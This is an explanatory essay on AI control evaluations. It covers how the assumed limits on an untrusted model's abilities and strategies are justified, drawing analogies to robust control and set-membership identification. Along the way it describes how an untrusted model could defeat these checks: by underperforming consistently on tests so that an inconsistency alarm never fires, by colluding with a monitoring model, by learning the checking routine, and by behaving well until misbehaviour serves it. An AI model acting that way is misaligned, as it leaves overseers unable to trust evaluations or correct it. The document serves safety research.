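# Where the Assumed Limits on an Untrusted AI Model Should Come From

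## What is a bound on an untrusted model, and why is one needed?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to prevent an AI model from causing serious harm even if the model is trying to. It is needed because developers train a large model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and they have no reliable way to inspect the finished model and confirm what its goals are. A model is *untrusted* if its operators don't have enough evidence to rule out that it is working against them, even though it may well be harmless.

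They therefore surround it with *safeguards*, meaning restrictions on what it can reach, software that monitors its output, and people who check its work. A *control evaluation* tests whether the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a form of the test in which a team of people, the red team, decides how the untrusted model behaves and tries to cause a safety violation despite the safeguards. The result is used in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

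Safety cases come from industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, and they fit AI less well. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the older safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it. An aircraft engineer can read many of a component's limits off its design, but people writing a safety case for an AI model have to assume or estimate the model's limits. A *bound* is an assumed limit on what the untrusted model can do or which strategies it would use.

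### A guarantee with a condition

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, describes how to make a control argument. Whoever makes one assumes that the AI system pursues its best strategy for causing an unacceptable outcome, lists the strategies open to the system, and tries to show that the safeguards defeat each one.

This worst case covers only the model's intentions. A model that can keep a plan going for ten minutes has a different best strategy from one that can keep it going for a month, so a red team has to decide which model to play. *Safety Cases* notes that control depends on capability evaluations, and that the assumptions behind those evaluations may need further research. Every control evaluation therefore yields a conditional claim that harm is unlikely if the model stays within the bound. Evaluators learn very little about a model outside it.

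In February 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans, and that these limits, given the company's security and monitoring, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult for the model. Without these limits, the same monitoring would no longer support that conclusion.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined the argument and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. One of its two major objections, in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was that there was "very limited evidence upper-bounding the autonomous capabilities" of the model. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's own employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch worrying new abilities. Such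 verdicts also become outdated quickly. In its report for February to July 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What a bound can limit

An evaluation may need several bounds at once, and evidence for one kind often does nothing for another.

A *capability* bound limits what the model could do if it tried. For example, the bound might be that the model cannot finish a week-long programming job without a mistake that a reviewer would notice. The relevant abilities can be specific. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, has separate headings for opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

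A *strategy* bound limits what the model would choose to do among the things it can do. If a red team only tries to hide faults in code, for example, the evaluators have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the model would not try to talk an employee into turning a check off. Strategy bounds seem the hardest to defend. A capability bound, if true, holds whatever the model wants, but a strategy bound depends on what the model wants, which the operators do not know. A list of strategies can also include only the ones its writers thought of.

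Other bounds concern the model's *knowledge of the safeguards*. For example, evaluators might assume that the model does not know which tenth of its answers a person will reread. This assumption can become false without any change in the model if somebody leaves a description of the checking routine where the model can read it.

A *coordination* bound limits what copies of a model, or different models, can arrange among themselves. An example is the assumption that two copies checking each other's work cannot agree to let bad work through. Developers like to use one AI model to monitor another because people are too slow to read everything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a safety case that relies on this monitoring can fail if the monitoring model colludes with the model it monitors.

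### How doubt about the bound enters the risk

Since the guarantee is conditional, the operators still need to know how much risk they are taking overall. The law of total probability splits the chance of harm into two parts, according to whether the bound holds:

P(harm) = P(harm given the bound holds) × P(bound holds) + P(harm given the bound fails) × P(bound fails)

The control evaluation supplies an estimate of the first factor. It supplies none for the chance of harm once the bound has failed, because the red team never played a model of that kind. But no probability exceeds 1, so putting 1 in its place gives a ceiling:

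P(harm) ≤ P(harm given the bound holds) × P(bound holds) + P(bound fails)

Suppose the evaluation puts the chance of harm at 1% for a model within the bound, and the evaluators see a 10% chance that the bound is wrong. The ceiling on the overall chance of harm is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.109, or 10.9%. Ten of those 10.9 percentage points come from doubt about the bound. If the operators improve the safeguards until the 1% becomes 0.5%, the ceiling drops only to 10.45%, and even flawless safeguards would leave it at 10%. Halving the doubt about the bound instead lowers the ceiling to 5.95%. On these figures, another month spent on the evidence for the bound could reduce the ceiling far more than another month spent on the safeguards.

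Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this problem first. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who believes, with doubt x, that a system's probability of failure is below y. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong. The expert's overall probability of failure can then be as high as x + y − xy, which is the ceiling above in other letters. This total is never below x, however small y is. To claim a failure probability of one in a thousand on this basis, for example, an expert who believes the true figure is below one in ten thousand needs 99.91% confidence in that belief.

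Harm may not be certain once the bound fails. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used the same split for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk, but did not assume that a flawed argument makes catastrophe certain. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance is just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure but still small.

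The second number, the chance of harm if the bound is wrong, should be higher for an untrusted model than for a physics argument. A control evaluation assumes that the model is trying to do harm, and a model outside the bound has some means of doing it that the evaluators did not test. A mistake in a physics argument involves no such adversary. Safeguards built for a weaker model may still catch a stronger one, and if they did so half the time, the total in the worked example would be 5.9%. This figure also assumes that the model is trying to do harm. Operators who think that unlikely can scale it down, but they would then be relying on a judgement about the model's intentions, which control evaluations are meant to avoid.

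Doubts about ordinary software shrink quickly as it runs without failing. In one case calculated by Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 90% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.0005. Before any operating evidence, the worst-case probability of failure is still about 10%. After fifty demands on the system without a failure, it falls to 0.13%. The calculation requires that the demands represent real use and that somebody notices every failure. Neither is safe to assume of a model that may be working against its operators, since it could behave well until misbehaviour served its aims, or hide what it had done. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is reasonable to give that record some weight, but the same record would be stronger evidence for a reactor's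 shutdown software.

Relying on several bounds raises the confidence needed in each. If four independent bounds must all hold, and the evaluators will accept at most a 10% chance that any of them fails, they need about 97.4% confidence in each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a small, seven-part fragment of a safety case about misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part, which they thought very hard to reach, especially where the parts involve judgements about the future. Their calculation also assumes that the parts are independent, but bounds on one model probably are not, since a model that is cleverer than expected is likely to break several together. This correlation makes it somewhat more likely that all the bounds hold,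 but leaves fewer safeguards in place when any fails.

### The same problem in control engineering

Control engineers have worked with guarantees of this form for decades, and their vocabulary is useful. Cruise control illustrates most of it. The device measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has chosen, and adjusts the fuel supply to the engine. The car is the *plant*, the system to be controlled, and the cruise control is the *controller*. Hills, friction and air resistance are *disturbances*, outside forces that push the speed away from its target.

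The designer does not know exactly how much the car will weigh, because passengers and trailers change its weight. In the simulation on Caltech's *Cruise control* page, the mass varies by a factor of three, and the car still settles at the chosen speed within about five seconds each time. The range of masses is a simple *uncertainty set*, meaning all the systems that the designer treats as possible and guards against.

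*Robust control* is the branch of the field that designs for the whole set at once. In *Multivariable Robust Control*, Schuster (2023) teaches it in three steps. The first is to write down the uncertainty set, or, in the words of his slides, to "clarify what we know about what we don't know". The second is to check that the loop remains stable for every plant in the set, and the third is to check that it also performs well enough for all of them.

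No published control evaluation of an AI model appears to use robust control theory, so the comparison is an inference by analogy. The model is the plant (the system being controlled), the safeguards are the controller, and the bound is the edge of the uncertainty set. Unlike a car, whose weight is not chosen to thwart the driver, an untrusted model may choose its behavior to defeat the safeguards. The guarantee still holds within the set, because it covers every plant there, whether chance or an opponent selects it. But the guarantee ends at the edge of the set, and an opponent has a reason to operate there.

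The comparison also shows that a badly placed bound can restrict a controller more than necessary. In Schuster's example, the controller must cope with one "extreme" plant. To keep the mathematics manageable, he represents the uncertainty as a set containing this plant and many others. To guarantee stability for the whole set, he has to cut the controller's gain, which is how strongly it reacts to an error, from 1.13 to 0.31. With the extreme plant alone, he could have raised the gain to 0.58 before the loop became unstable. He therefore gives up nearly half of the usable gain to protect against plants that are in the set only because of how he described the uncertainty. In addition, at a frequency where the uncertainty exceeds 100%, no controller can guarantee good performance across the set.

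Similarly, evaluators who assume that an AI model knows every safeguard, never slips and coordinates perfectly with its copies are unlikely to find safeguards that hold and still leave the model useful. They will reject systems that would have been safe to run. A bound that is too narrow is easier to design for but more dangerous. If a trailer makes the car four times as heavy as the lightest car in the design, the guarantee no longer applies. The controller may still cope, but nobody has shown that it will, and the paperwork looks the same as before. Likewise, an AI model whose abilities now exceed its bound can still be running behind safeguards that passed last month's evaluation.

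The control theorist Michael Safonov has called this dependence on prior bounds the Achilles heel of robust control. The method needs reliable bounds before design begins, and it gives engineers little guidance on what to do when the data contradict them. Safonov (2016), in *Robust control*, extended the criticism to adaptive controllers, which use incoming data to correct themselves. If their built-in assumptions are wrong, they can keep selecting a controller that destabilises the system over one that would stabilise it, even when the instability is obvious to a casual observer. His remedy is unfalsified control, an approach from the early 1990s that drops the prior assumptions and discards a controller only when the data provide evidence against it.

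The guarantee is still mathematically valid despite his complaint, because the proof covers every plant in the set. But the proof doesn't establish that the real plant is in the set. This is seldom a serious worry for a car, because the engineer can weigh it, but evaluators of an untrusted model have no measurement they can trust in the same way.

### Where a bound might come from

One possible source of a bound is *prior argument*, or reasoning from how developers built the model and where they run it. For instance, a model without memory between sessions cannot simply remember a plan from one session to the next. Another source is *measurement*. Evaluators set the model tasks, record its best performance and add a margin, though the result misleads them if the model holds back. Control engineers have a theory of this step called set-membership identification, which uses measurements to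 find the set of plants (the systems being controlled) that are consistent with the data. Evaluators can also *forecast* a limit from a sample of the model's behaviour or from the trend across earlier models.

These three are kinds of evidence about the model. *Convention* and *cost* instead determine how much the operators will guard against, and they cannot make a bound true. Makers of car electronics and aircraft software have standards that set how much assurance each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standards, so each developer decides for itself how much is enough. On cost, British safety regulation has the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Bishop and colleagues recall a proposal to add a matching principle for confidence, "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", which nobody had adopted when they wrote.

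They also describe how this question arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that went through licensing in the early 1990s. The software of its main protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in ten thousand demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The reviewers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure in a thousand demands would be acceptable, partly because they could make a stronger claim for the simpler hardware system that backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

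## How does set-membership identification turn data into a bound?

A robust controller depends on an uncertainty set that somebody has to produce. Most of the robust control literature assumes that this set covers the real plant's variations, as Waszak and Andrisani (1999) remarked in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation*, and methods for building accurate design models have received less attention. *System identification* is the branch of control engineering that works out a plant's equations from measurements of its inputs and outputs. *Set-membership identification* is a version that produces a set of possible plants instead of a single best estimate, and the edge of that set can serve as the bound.

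### A hard limit in place of a probability

Taragna's *Set Membership Estimation Theory* introduces the method with a resistor. An engineer passes several known currents through it and reads the voltage each time. By Ohm's law, each voltage should equal the resistance times the current, but every reading contains some error, so the readings give slightly different values for the resistance. To conclude anything from the readings, the engineer has to assume something about the errors.

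Engineers usually treat the errors as random draws from a known probability distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero, and calculate a best estimate with a margin around it. In set-membership identification, the engineer assumes only that no error exceeds a stated size, the *error bound*, usually written ε. The engineer does not need to know how often errors of each size occur or whether they cancel out. The answer is the set of all resistances that could have produced the readings with errors no larger than ε.

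Milanese and Vicino (1991), in *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty*, date this approach to the late 1960s. It began as a way to track a moving system from imperfect readings. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit Hans Witsenhausen with the idea and Fred Schweppe with the first practical algorithm. In Bertsekas and Rhodes's own version, the set of all system states consistent with the readings and the assumed error limits contains all the information in the readings. Other engineers, including Fogel and Huang (1982) and Milanese and Belforte (1982), applied the idea to a plant's *parameters*, the fixed numbers in its equations.

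Set-membership identification gives up the probability distribution for practical reasons. There may be too little data to establish one, or the errors may not be random, as Borchers, Raković and Findeisen point out in *Set Membership Parameter Estimation and Design of Experiments Using Homothety*. For example, an equation that leaves out part of the plant's behaviour will be wrong in the same direction every time the plant behaves that way.

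If a hundred readings have independent random errors that average zero, their mean is typically ten times as accurate as one reading. An engineer who has assumed only a limit on each error can't claim that improvement, since all hundred errors might be in the same direction. A hard limit is also stricter than a bell curve about rare large errors. The bell curve allows for them, but a single error beyond the hard limit is enough to make the conclusion false.

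### How each measurement cuts the set

For a linear equation with several parameters, reading number i has the form

yᵢ = φᵢ·θ + eᵢ, with |eᵢ| ≤ ε

Here yᵢ is the measured output, θ is the list of unknown parameters, φᵢ is the list of known inputs that multiply them, and eᵢ is the error. The *feasible set* contains all the parameter values consistent with the data, the form of the equation and the error bound:

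F = {θ : |yᵢ − φᵢ·θ| ≤ ε for every reading i}

If the equation has the right form and no error exceeded ε, the true θ must be in F, because the errors it implies are the ones that occurred. The guarantee requires only those conditions, so even two readings give a valid set, although it may be large.

Each reading gives two inequalities, yᵢ − ε ≤ φᵢ·θ ≤ yᵢ + ε. With one unknown parameter, the values of θ that satisfy both form an interval. With two, they form a strip between parallel lines, and with three, a slab between parallel planes. The feasible set is the overlap of these regions across all readings, so a new reading can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. A stronger input gives a narrower region. With one parameter and input u, the interval is 2ε/|u| wide, so an input ten times as strong makes it a tenth as wide.

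The overlap of many slabs is a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. It can have many faces as readings accumulate. Borchers and colleagues note that usually only a few of the inequalities touch the boundary and that engineers can discard the rest, but the shape may still be too complicated for the next stage of design. Engineers therefore enclose it in a simpler shape. A box is defined by the smallest and largest feasible values of each parameter, which a computer can find by solving two standard optimisation problems. Schweppe and later Fogel and Huang used an ellipsoid, which can be described with a small, fixed number of values regardless of how many readings there are.

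The enclosing shape has to contain the whole feasible set, so it always includes the true value, but it also includes values that the data have excluded. Suppose an engineer connects two resistors in series and finds that their combined resistance is between 9 and 10 ohms. Either resistor alone could have almost any value up to 10 ohms, so the enclosing box runs from 0 to 10 ohms for each. One corner of the box puts both resistors at 10 ohms, for a total of 20, which is at least twice what the engineer measured. A controller designed for the whole box must handle that pair. The same waste occurs in Schuster's example, where the designer lost nearly half of the usable gain by using a convenient description of the uncertainty.

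Disagreement among the readings makes a feasible set smaller, which surprises people used to statistics. Suppose the true θ is 2, the error bound is 0.5, and the engineer takes two readings at u = 1. If both readings are perfect, at 2.0, the feasible set runs from 1.5 to 2.5. If the readings are as bad as the bound permits, at 1.5 and 2.5, the first allows values from 1 to 2 and the second allows values from 2 to 3. Only 2 is in both ranges, so the two worst possible readings identify θ exactly. Taragna derives the same effect for a limit on the combined size of the errors. In Bertsekas and Rhodes's 1971 formulas, the ellipsoid of possible states also shrinks as the mismatch between predicted and actual readings accumulates. A small feasible set can therefore mean that the data are informative, or that they nearly contradict the assumptions.

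### Four error bounds and one set of data

A small example shows both possibilities. Suppose a plant obeys y = θu + e and the true θ is 2, which the engineer doesn't know. The instrument reads y = 2.4 when u = 1 and y = 3.8 when u = 2. The correct outputs are 2 and 4, so the errors e are +0.4 and −0.2.

The first reading limits θ to between 2.4 − ε and 2.4 + ε. The second limits it to between (3.8 − ε)/2 and (3.8 + ε)/2. The result depends on the error bound the engineer has chosen:

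| Error bound ε | θ allowed by the first reading | θ allowed by the second reading | Feasible set | Contains the true value, 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 to 2.9 | 1.65 to 2.15 | 1.9 to 2.15 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 1.7 to 2.1 | 2.0 to 2.1 | Yes, at the very edge |
| 0.35 | 2.05 to 2.75 | 1.725 to 2.075 | 2.05 to 2.075 | No |
| 0.2 | 2.2 to 2.6 | 1.8 to 2.0 | Empty | No |

With a bound of 0.5, the answer is correct but fairly loose. With a bound of 0.2, the two intervals do not overlap, so no value of θ fits both readings and the engineer knows that something is wrong.

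The bound of 0.35 is the dangerous one, because it is false and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. The first error was 0.4, which exceeds the bound, so the feasible set excludes the true value. The resulting interval is also only a tenth as wide as the correct one, so an engineer who judged the two analyses by their precision would choose the wrong one.

The two intervals first meet when 2.4 − ε = (3.8 + ε)/2, which gives ε = 1/3. This is the smallest error bound consistent with the data, and it leaves a single value for θ, about 2.067. The true errors reach 0.4, so any error bound of at least 1/3 but less than 0.4 passes the check and excludes the true θ. Lauricella and Fagiano have a method for estimating an unknown error bound from data, but the smallest bound that passes is not a safe choice by itself.

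More data may expose the mistake, depending on the data. If the engineer repeats the first experiment, with u = 1, and reads 2.3, the bound of 0.35 allows any θ from 1.95 to 2.65, which doesn't shrink the false set. If the engineer instead raises the input to u = 10 and reads 20.1, the same bound allows θ from 1.975 to 2.045. This range doesn't overlap the false set at all, so the bound of 0.35 fails. Under the bound of 0.5, the same reading narrows the set to between 1.96 and 2.06, which still contains the true value. The larger input helps because an error of a given size now shifts the estimate of θ by only a tenth as much.

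### What an empty set proves

An empty feasible set proves that at least one assumption is false, and Novara, in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear models*, then calls the assumptions "falsified by data". If the set is not empty, the field conventionally calls them "validated". Later data may still contradict them, as Milanese and Novara (2004) acknowledge in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems* with a reference to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, so "unfalsified" is more accurate.

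The empty set doesn't show which assumption is false. In the example with ε = 0.2, one engineer might decide that the instrument is worse than its data sheet, raise the error bound to 0.5, and conclude that θ lies between 1.9 and 2.15. Another might trust the instrument and conclude that the equation is wrong. If the plant has a constant offset c, so that y = θu + c + e, then θ = 1.4 and c = 1 reproduce both readings exactly. With ε still at 0.2, the feasible values of θ run from 1.0 to 1.8.

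Both repairs give a non-empty set, and the two ranges don't overlap. The first engineer is right, but the two readings can't show this. A reading at u = 10 would settle it, because the instrument would read 20.1 and the second engineer's equation allows at most 18.6 there. Until somebody takes that reading, the engineers have to choose based on what they believe about instruments and plants, which the feasible set was supposed to make unnecessary.

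Loosening every assumption does not solve the problem either. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so an engineer who assumes nothing about the plant learns nothing about how it behaves between measurements. Taragna warns in *Set Membership Identification with Unmodeled Dynamics* that overly weak assumptions leave a huge or even unbounded set.

Milanese and Novara assume only that errors stay below ε and that the plant's output never changes faster than a rate γ as its inputs change. They don't require an equation of any particular form. If the plant gave a reading of y at one setting, its output at a setting a distance d away lies between y − ε − γd and y + ε + γd. For instance, a reading of 10 with ε = 1 and γ = 2 limits the output three units away to between 3 and 17. With several readings, the engineer takes the lowest of the upper limits and the highest of the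 lower ones.

These limits are the tightest possible under the assumptions, and they widen steadily with distance from the nearest measurement. The data also give a minimum γ for each ε. These minimums form a curve, and the data falsify every pair of assumptions below it. The engineer has to choose a pair above the curve but cannot use consistency with the data to decide which, because all of those pairs are consistent with it.

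### Blaming the noise or the plant

The same check can begin with a finished uncertainty set. Roy Smith and John Doyle presented such a test at a 1989 conference in a paper titled *Model Invalidation*. The journal version, Smith and Doyle (1992), is titled *Model Validation*, although they write that strictly "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". By "model" they mean the equations together with limits on two kinds of uncertainty.

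One kind is *noise*, which adds to the output whatever the input is. The other is *unmodelled dynamics*, which are responses of the plant to its input that the equations leave out, such as the slight twisting of a car's drive shaft when the engine pulls harder. The distinction matters for safety because unmodelled dynamics can make a stable control loop unstable, whereas noise in a linear model can only make the output inaccurate. Yet the identification methods popular at the time treated the whole misfit between equations and data as noise, so they could not reveal an instability that the equations did not already predict.

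Smith and Doyle's test takes the equations, the two limits and a record of inputs and outputs, and checks whether any noise and any unmodelled dynamics within the limits could have produced exactly that record. If none could, the data have invalidated the model. Otherwise the data are consistent with the model, but the noise and dynamics that the calculation found may not be the ones that occurred.

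Smith and Doyle worked with the frequencies in the signals, while Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994), in *A time-domain approach to model validation*, worked directly with the measurements over time. They showed that, for one common class of unmodelled dynamics, the question reduces to a list of inequalities. Suppose the dynamics are assumed to amplify a signal by at most a factor γ. Dynamics within this limit could have produced the record if and only if, at every moment, the total size of the output so far is at most γ times the total size of the input so far. A violation at any moment is enough to reject the model.

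Smith and Dullerud, in *Nonlinear Functional Characterizations of Uncertainty in Model Validation*, describe the numerical result of such a test as a lower bound on the mismatch between model and plant. A designer would like to know the upper bound, but the data can prove only that the plant differs from the model by at least some amount.

A further difficulty, which Smith and Doyle acknowledge, is that an engineer can attribute a misfit entirely to noise or entirely to unmodelled dynamics. Suppose the equation predicts an output of 2 at u = 1, and the instrument reads 2.4. Noise of 0.4 would explain the difference, and so would a plant that responds 20% more strongly than the equation predicts. If the engineer allows for plenty of noise, almost any claim about the plant will therefore fit the data. *Estimating disturbances and model uncertainty in model validation for robust control* (Oomen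 and Bosgra, 2008) calls the problem ill-posed and the results of a straightforward test "overly optimistic". The test allows the noise to depend on the input, but noise that does so is really part of the plant's response.

Their remedy has two parts, and both rely on real noise being independent of the input. The first is to repeat the same input many times. The plant's response stays the same while the noise varies, so the spread in the outputs shows how large the noise is. The second is to increase the input. In the example, raising u from 1 to 10 raises the predicted output to 20. If the plant really responds 20% more strongly, the output will be about 24, and noise of 0.4 is too small to account for the difference. If the original difference was only noise, the output will stay within about 0.4 of 20.

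Smith and Doyle also propose running the test continuously on a plant in service. Wear would appear as a gradual increase in the noise or unmodelled dynamics needed to explain the data, and a sudden failure would appear as a jump.

### From plants to AI models

No published control evaluation of an AI model appears to use set-membership identification or model invalidation, so applying them is again an inference by analogy. The parameters correspond to the model's abilities, the measurements to its test results, and the error bound to an assumed limit on the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a model can do and what a test got it to do. The feasible set is every level of ability consistent with the results and that limit, and its upper end is a capability bound.

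Set-membership identification suits an untrusted model better than statistics does in one respect. Its guarantee, like that of robust control, holds whether errors arise by chance or an opponent chooses them, provided every error stays within the error bound. A statistical margin can fail if the model chooses its errors to mislead, even when each error is small.

A voltmeter can read high or low. A model's test score, however, can understate its ability but not overstate it, barring luck, memorised answers or a badly designed test, because a model that completes a task is able to do it. Leaving those exceptions aside, if the score is s and we assume it falls short of the real ability by at most g, the real ability lies between s and s + g. Suppose g is 10 points, and two tests of the same ability give scores of 70 and 74. The first allows abilities from 70 to 80 and the second allows 74 to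 84, so the feasible set is the overlap, 74 to 80, whose upper end comes from the lower score.

This is a weakness if the model may be holding back. Suppose its real ability is 80 and it underperforms on both tests, scoring 50 and 52. The feasible set then runs from 52 to 60. Like the set for the error bound of 0.35, it is narrow and consistent but doesn't contain the true value. If the model underperforms on only one test and scores 50 and 74, the set is empty, which triggers the alarm. The alarm responds to inconsistency between results, so a model that holds back by a similar amount every time won't trigger it.

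Adding the margin to the best score alone is more cautious than using the feasible set, because it requires the assumed gap to hold only for the test on which the model did best, not for every test. In the case with scores of 50 and 74, it gives a limit of 84, which is above the model's real ability. The two calculations can work together, with the best score setting the limit and the feasible set serving as an alarm, but neither would have caught the model that scored 50 and 52.

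The analogy is weakest at the error bound. An engineer can check a voltmeter against a known voltage, but evaluators don't know an untrusted model's real ability, so they can't check the gap between that ability and its score. Oomen and Bosgra's remedy doesn't carry over reliably either, because it depends on noise that is independent of the input. An untrusted model reads the test, so it may underperform more on the tests that matter most. A low score is ambiguous in the same way as an engineer's misfit, because the model may be weak or the test may have drawn out little of its ability. Repeating the test would help if the gap varied by chance, but not if the model deliberately kept it constant.

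We also have no equation that connects a score on a programming test to the ability to sabotage a codebase unnoticed, the way Ohm's law connects resistance to voltage. Milanese and Novara's approach doesn't need such an equation, but it does need a distance between tasks and a limit on how fast performance can change with that distance. Without both, we can't conclude anything definite about an untested task from a test result, however similar the two tasks may look to a person.

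Set-membership methods also usually assume that the parameters stay fixed while measurements accumulate. Further training, new tools or more computing time per answer can raise an AI model's abilities, and a bound derived before such a change no longer applies after it. When a parameter may drift, an engineer can widen the feasible set a little before each new measurement. Doing the same for an AI model would require a limit on how much each change can add to its abilities, and that limit would be another assumption to justify.

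The theory is still useful for choosing tests. In *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control*, Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2020) describe a controller that updates its feasible set as it runs and selects inputs partly for what they will reveal. It concentrates on reducing the uncertainty that most affects its performance, rather than shrinking the set equally in all directions. Meanwhile, it keeps the system within its limits for every parameter value still in the set. Evaluators could similarly spend most of their effort on testing the abilities that the safeguards depend on, and keep the safeguards strong enough for every level of ability that the results have not excluded.

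A check similar to Smith and Doyle's continuous one is possible after a model's release. If the deployed model completes a task that its capability bound ruled out, the bound is false, regardless of the test results. Evaluators would then have to decide whether the tests missed an ability the model already had or an update added it, and the answer would determine which other bounds they should stop trusting.

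## Can the size of the bound be learned from data too?

Every feasible set described so far depends on an error bound that somebody chose. In the example where the true θ was 2, one choice led to a correct answer and another to a precise but false one, so it would help to estimate the bound from data. Most set-membership methods assume that the engineer already knows the bound. Lauricella and Fagiano (2020), in *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*, point out that engineers often have only a rough idea of how large the noise is, and give a procedure for estimating its bound.

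### Adding back the leftover error

The procedure is for a stable linear plant, in which the effect of any push dies away over time. The engineer has a record of inputs and noisy outputs, and knows that the noise has some limit but not what it is. The first step is to guess a limit that is certainly too low, such as zero. The engineer then looks for an equation that predicts each output from earlier outputs and from the inputs, and has a computer find the smallest extra allowance λ that lets some equation fit the whole record:

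|measured output − predicted output| ≤ guess + λ, for every reading

This λ is the leftover error. When the equation predicts only one step ahead, noise contributes to λ twice, because it affects both the output being predicted and the earlier outputs that the prediction starts from. Lauricella and Fagiano separate the two by predicting further ahead. In a stable plant, the starting point matters less the further ahead the prediction goes, so a prediction a hundred steps ahead depends almost entirely on the inputs, which the engineer knows exactly. The only noise that still matters is in the output being predicted, and the guess already covers part of it. With enough data, λ therefore settles at the true noise limit minus the guess, and the engineer adds λ to the guess to correct it. To check the result, the engineer repeats the calculation with the corrected limit, and λ should now fall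 to zero at long horizons.

An equation too simple for the plant also leaves an error that doesn't fade, so the engineer has to start with more terms than the plant probably needs. Once the noise limit is settled, the engineer can remove terms until the error reappears, which shows how many the plant needs.

Lauricella and Fagiano tested the procedure on a simulated plant with three outputs, whose noise limits were 1, 1 and 0.1. They guessed 0.7, 0.7 and 0.07 and predicted up to 150 steps ahead. The leftover errors settled at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.03, exactly the amounts by which the guesses were too low. However, the conditions were favourable because the simulated noise was equally likely to take any value within its limits and they used about 5,000 readings, so many of the errors were close to the extremes.

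### Why the estimate comes from below

λ is the smallest allowance that fits the readings in the record. Each new reading adds a condition, so it can raise λ or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The true limit covers every reading the plant could ever produce, including those that are not in the record. At long horizons, the estimate from a finite record therefore cannot exceed the true limit, and will usually fall short of it. Lauricella and Fagiano prove that the shortfall becomes as small as the engineer likes with enough data. But any error that remains is in the dangerous direction, because a noise limit that is too low can exclude the true plant from the feasible set.

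Their proof also assumes that, as the record grows, the data come arbitrarily close to every combination of inputs, outputs and noise that the plant can produce. They describe this as the usual requirement for sufficiently varied inputs, combined with a "bound-exploring property of the noise". The engineer can choose sufficiently varied inputs but has no control over the noise.

Suppose a sensor's error stays within 0.5 except in one reading in a thousand, when it reaches 1. A record of 500 readings has about a 61% chance of containing no large errors. The procedure would then set a limit of at most about 0.5, and the check would pass because nothing in the record contradicts that limit.

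Engineers usually compensate for finite data by multiplying the estimated error by a factor greater than 1. Lauricella and Fagiano use 1.2 for the error of their prediction equations. When they tried a factor of 1 instead, the errors on fresh data exceeded the limits the method was supposed to guarantee. They acknowledge that in a real application nobody will know whether the factor is larger than necessary. A factor that is too small is easier to detect, because new data may leave the feasible set empty. They describe the factor as expressing the engineer's confidence that the record is informative. The engineer therefore still has to use judgement, but to choose the factor rather than the noise limit.

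*Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026), which locates an object from its measured distances to other points, corrects a wrong limit in a similar way. In one simulation, the assumed limit on the measurement error was 2%, but one measurement in ten could be wrong by as much as 50%. Whenever no location fit all the measurements within the assumed limits, the method computed the smallest enlargement of the limits that allowed one. Needing an enlargement proves that the old limits were too low. But the new limits are only the smallest that fit the data, and the real errors may be larger, just as one error in the θ example was 0.4 although the smallest consistent error bound was 1/3.

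### Why extreme errors are informative

Large errors also determine how quickly a feasible set shrinks when the engineer already knows the error bound ε. In the equation y = θu + e, suppose a candidate value is θ + d, where θ is the true value. The error it implies for a reading is e − du. The reading excludes the candidate only if this implied error is outside the bound, which requires the real error e to be within |du| of ε or −ε. A candidate close to the truth can therefore be excluded only by a reading whose error is close to one of these limits.

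This is also why an overly large error bound leaves lasting uncertainty about θ. If the errors never exceed 0.4 and the engineer assumes 0.5, then at u = 1 no reading can exclude a candidate within 0.1 of the true θ. The feasible set stays at least 0.2 wide however many readings the engineer takes at that input.

Recent work has quantified this effect. *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership* (2023) contains what it describes as the first analysis of how fast set-membership estimates converge for dynamical systems, and Xu and Li (2024), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems*, extended it to disturbances whose limits can have any convex shape. Xu and Li assume that the disturbances are random and independent, and that they have some chance of landing within any distance of their limits, however small that distance is.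 The speed of convergence depends on how that chance changes with the distance. If halving the distance halves the chance, ten times as many readings make the set about a tenth as wide, but if it quarters the chance, they make the set only about a third as wide.

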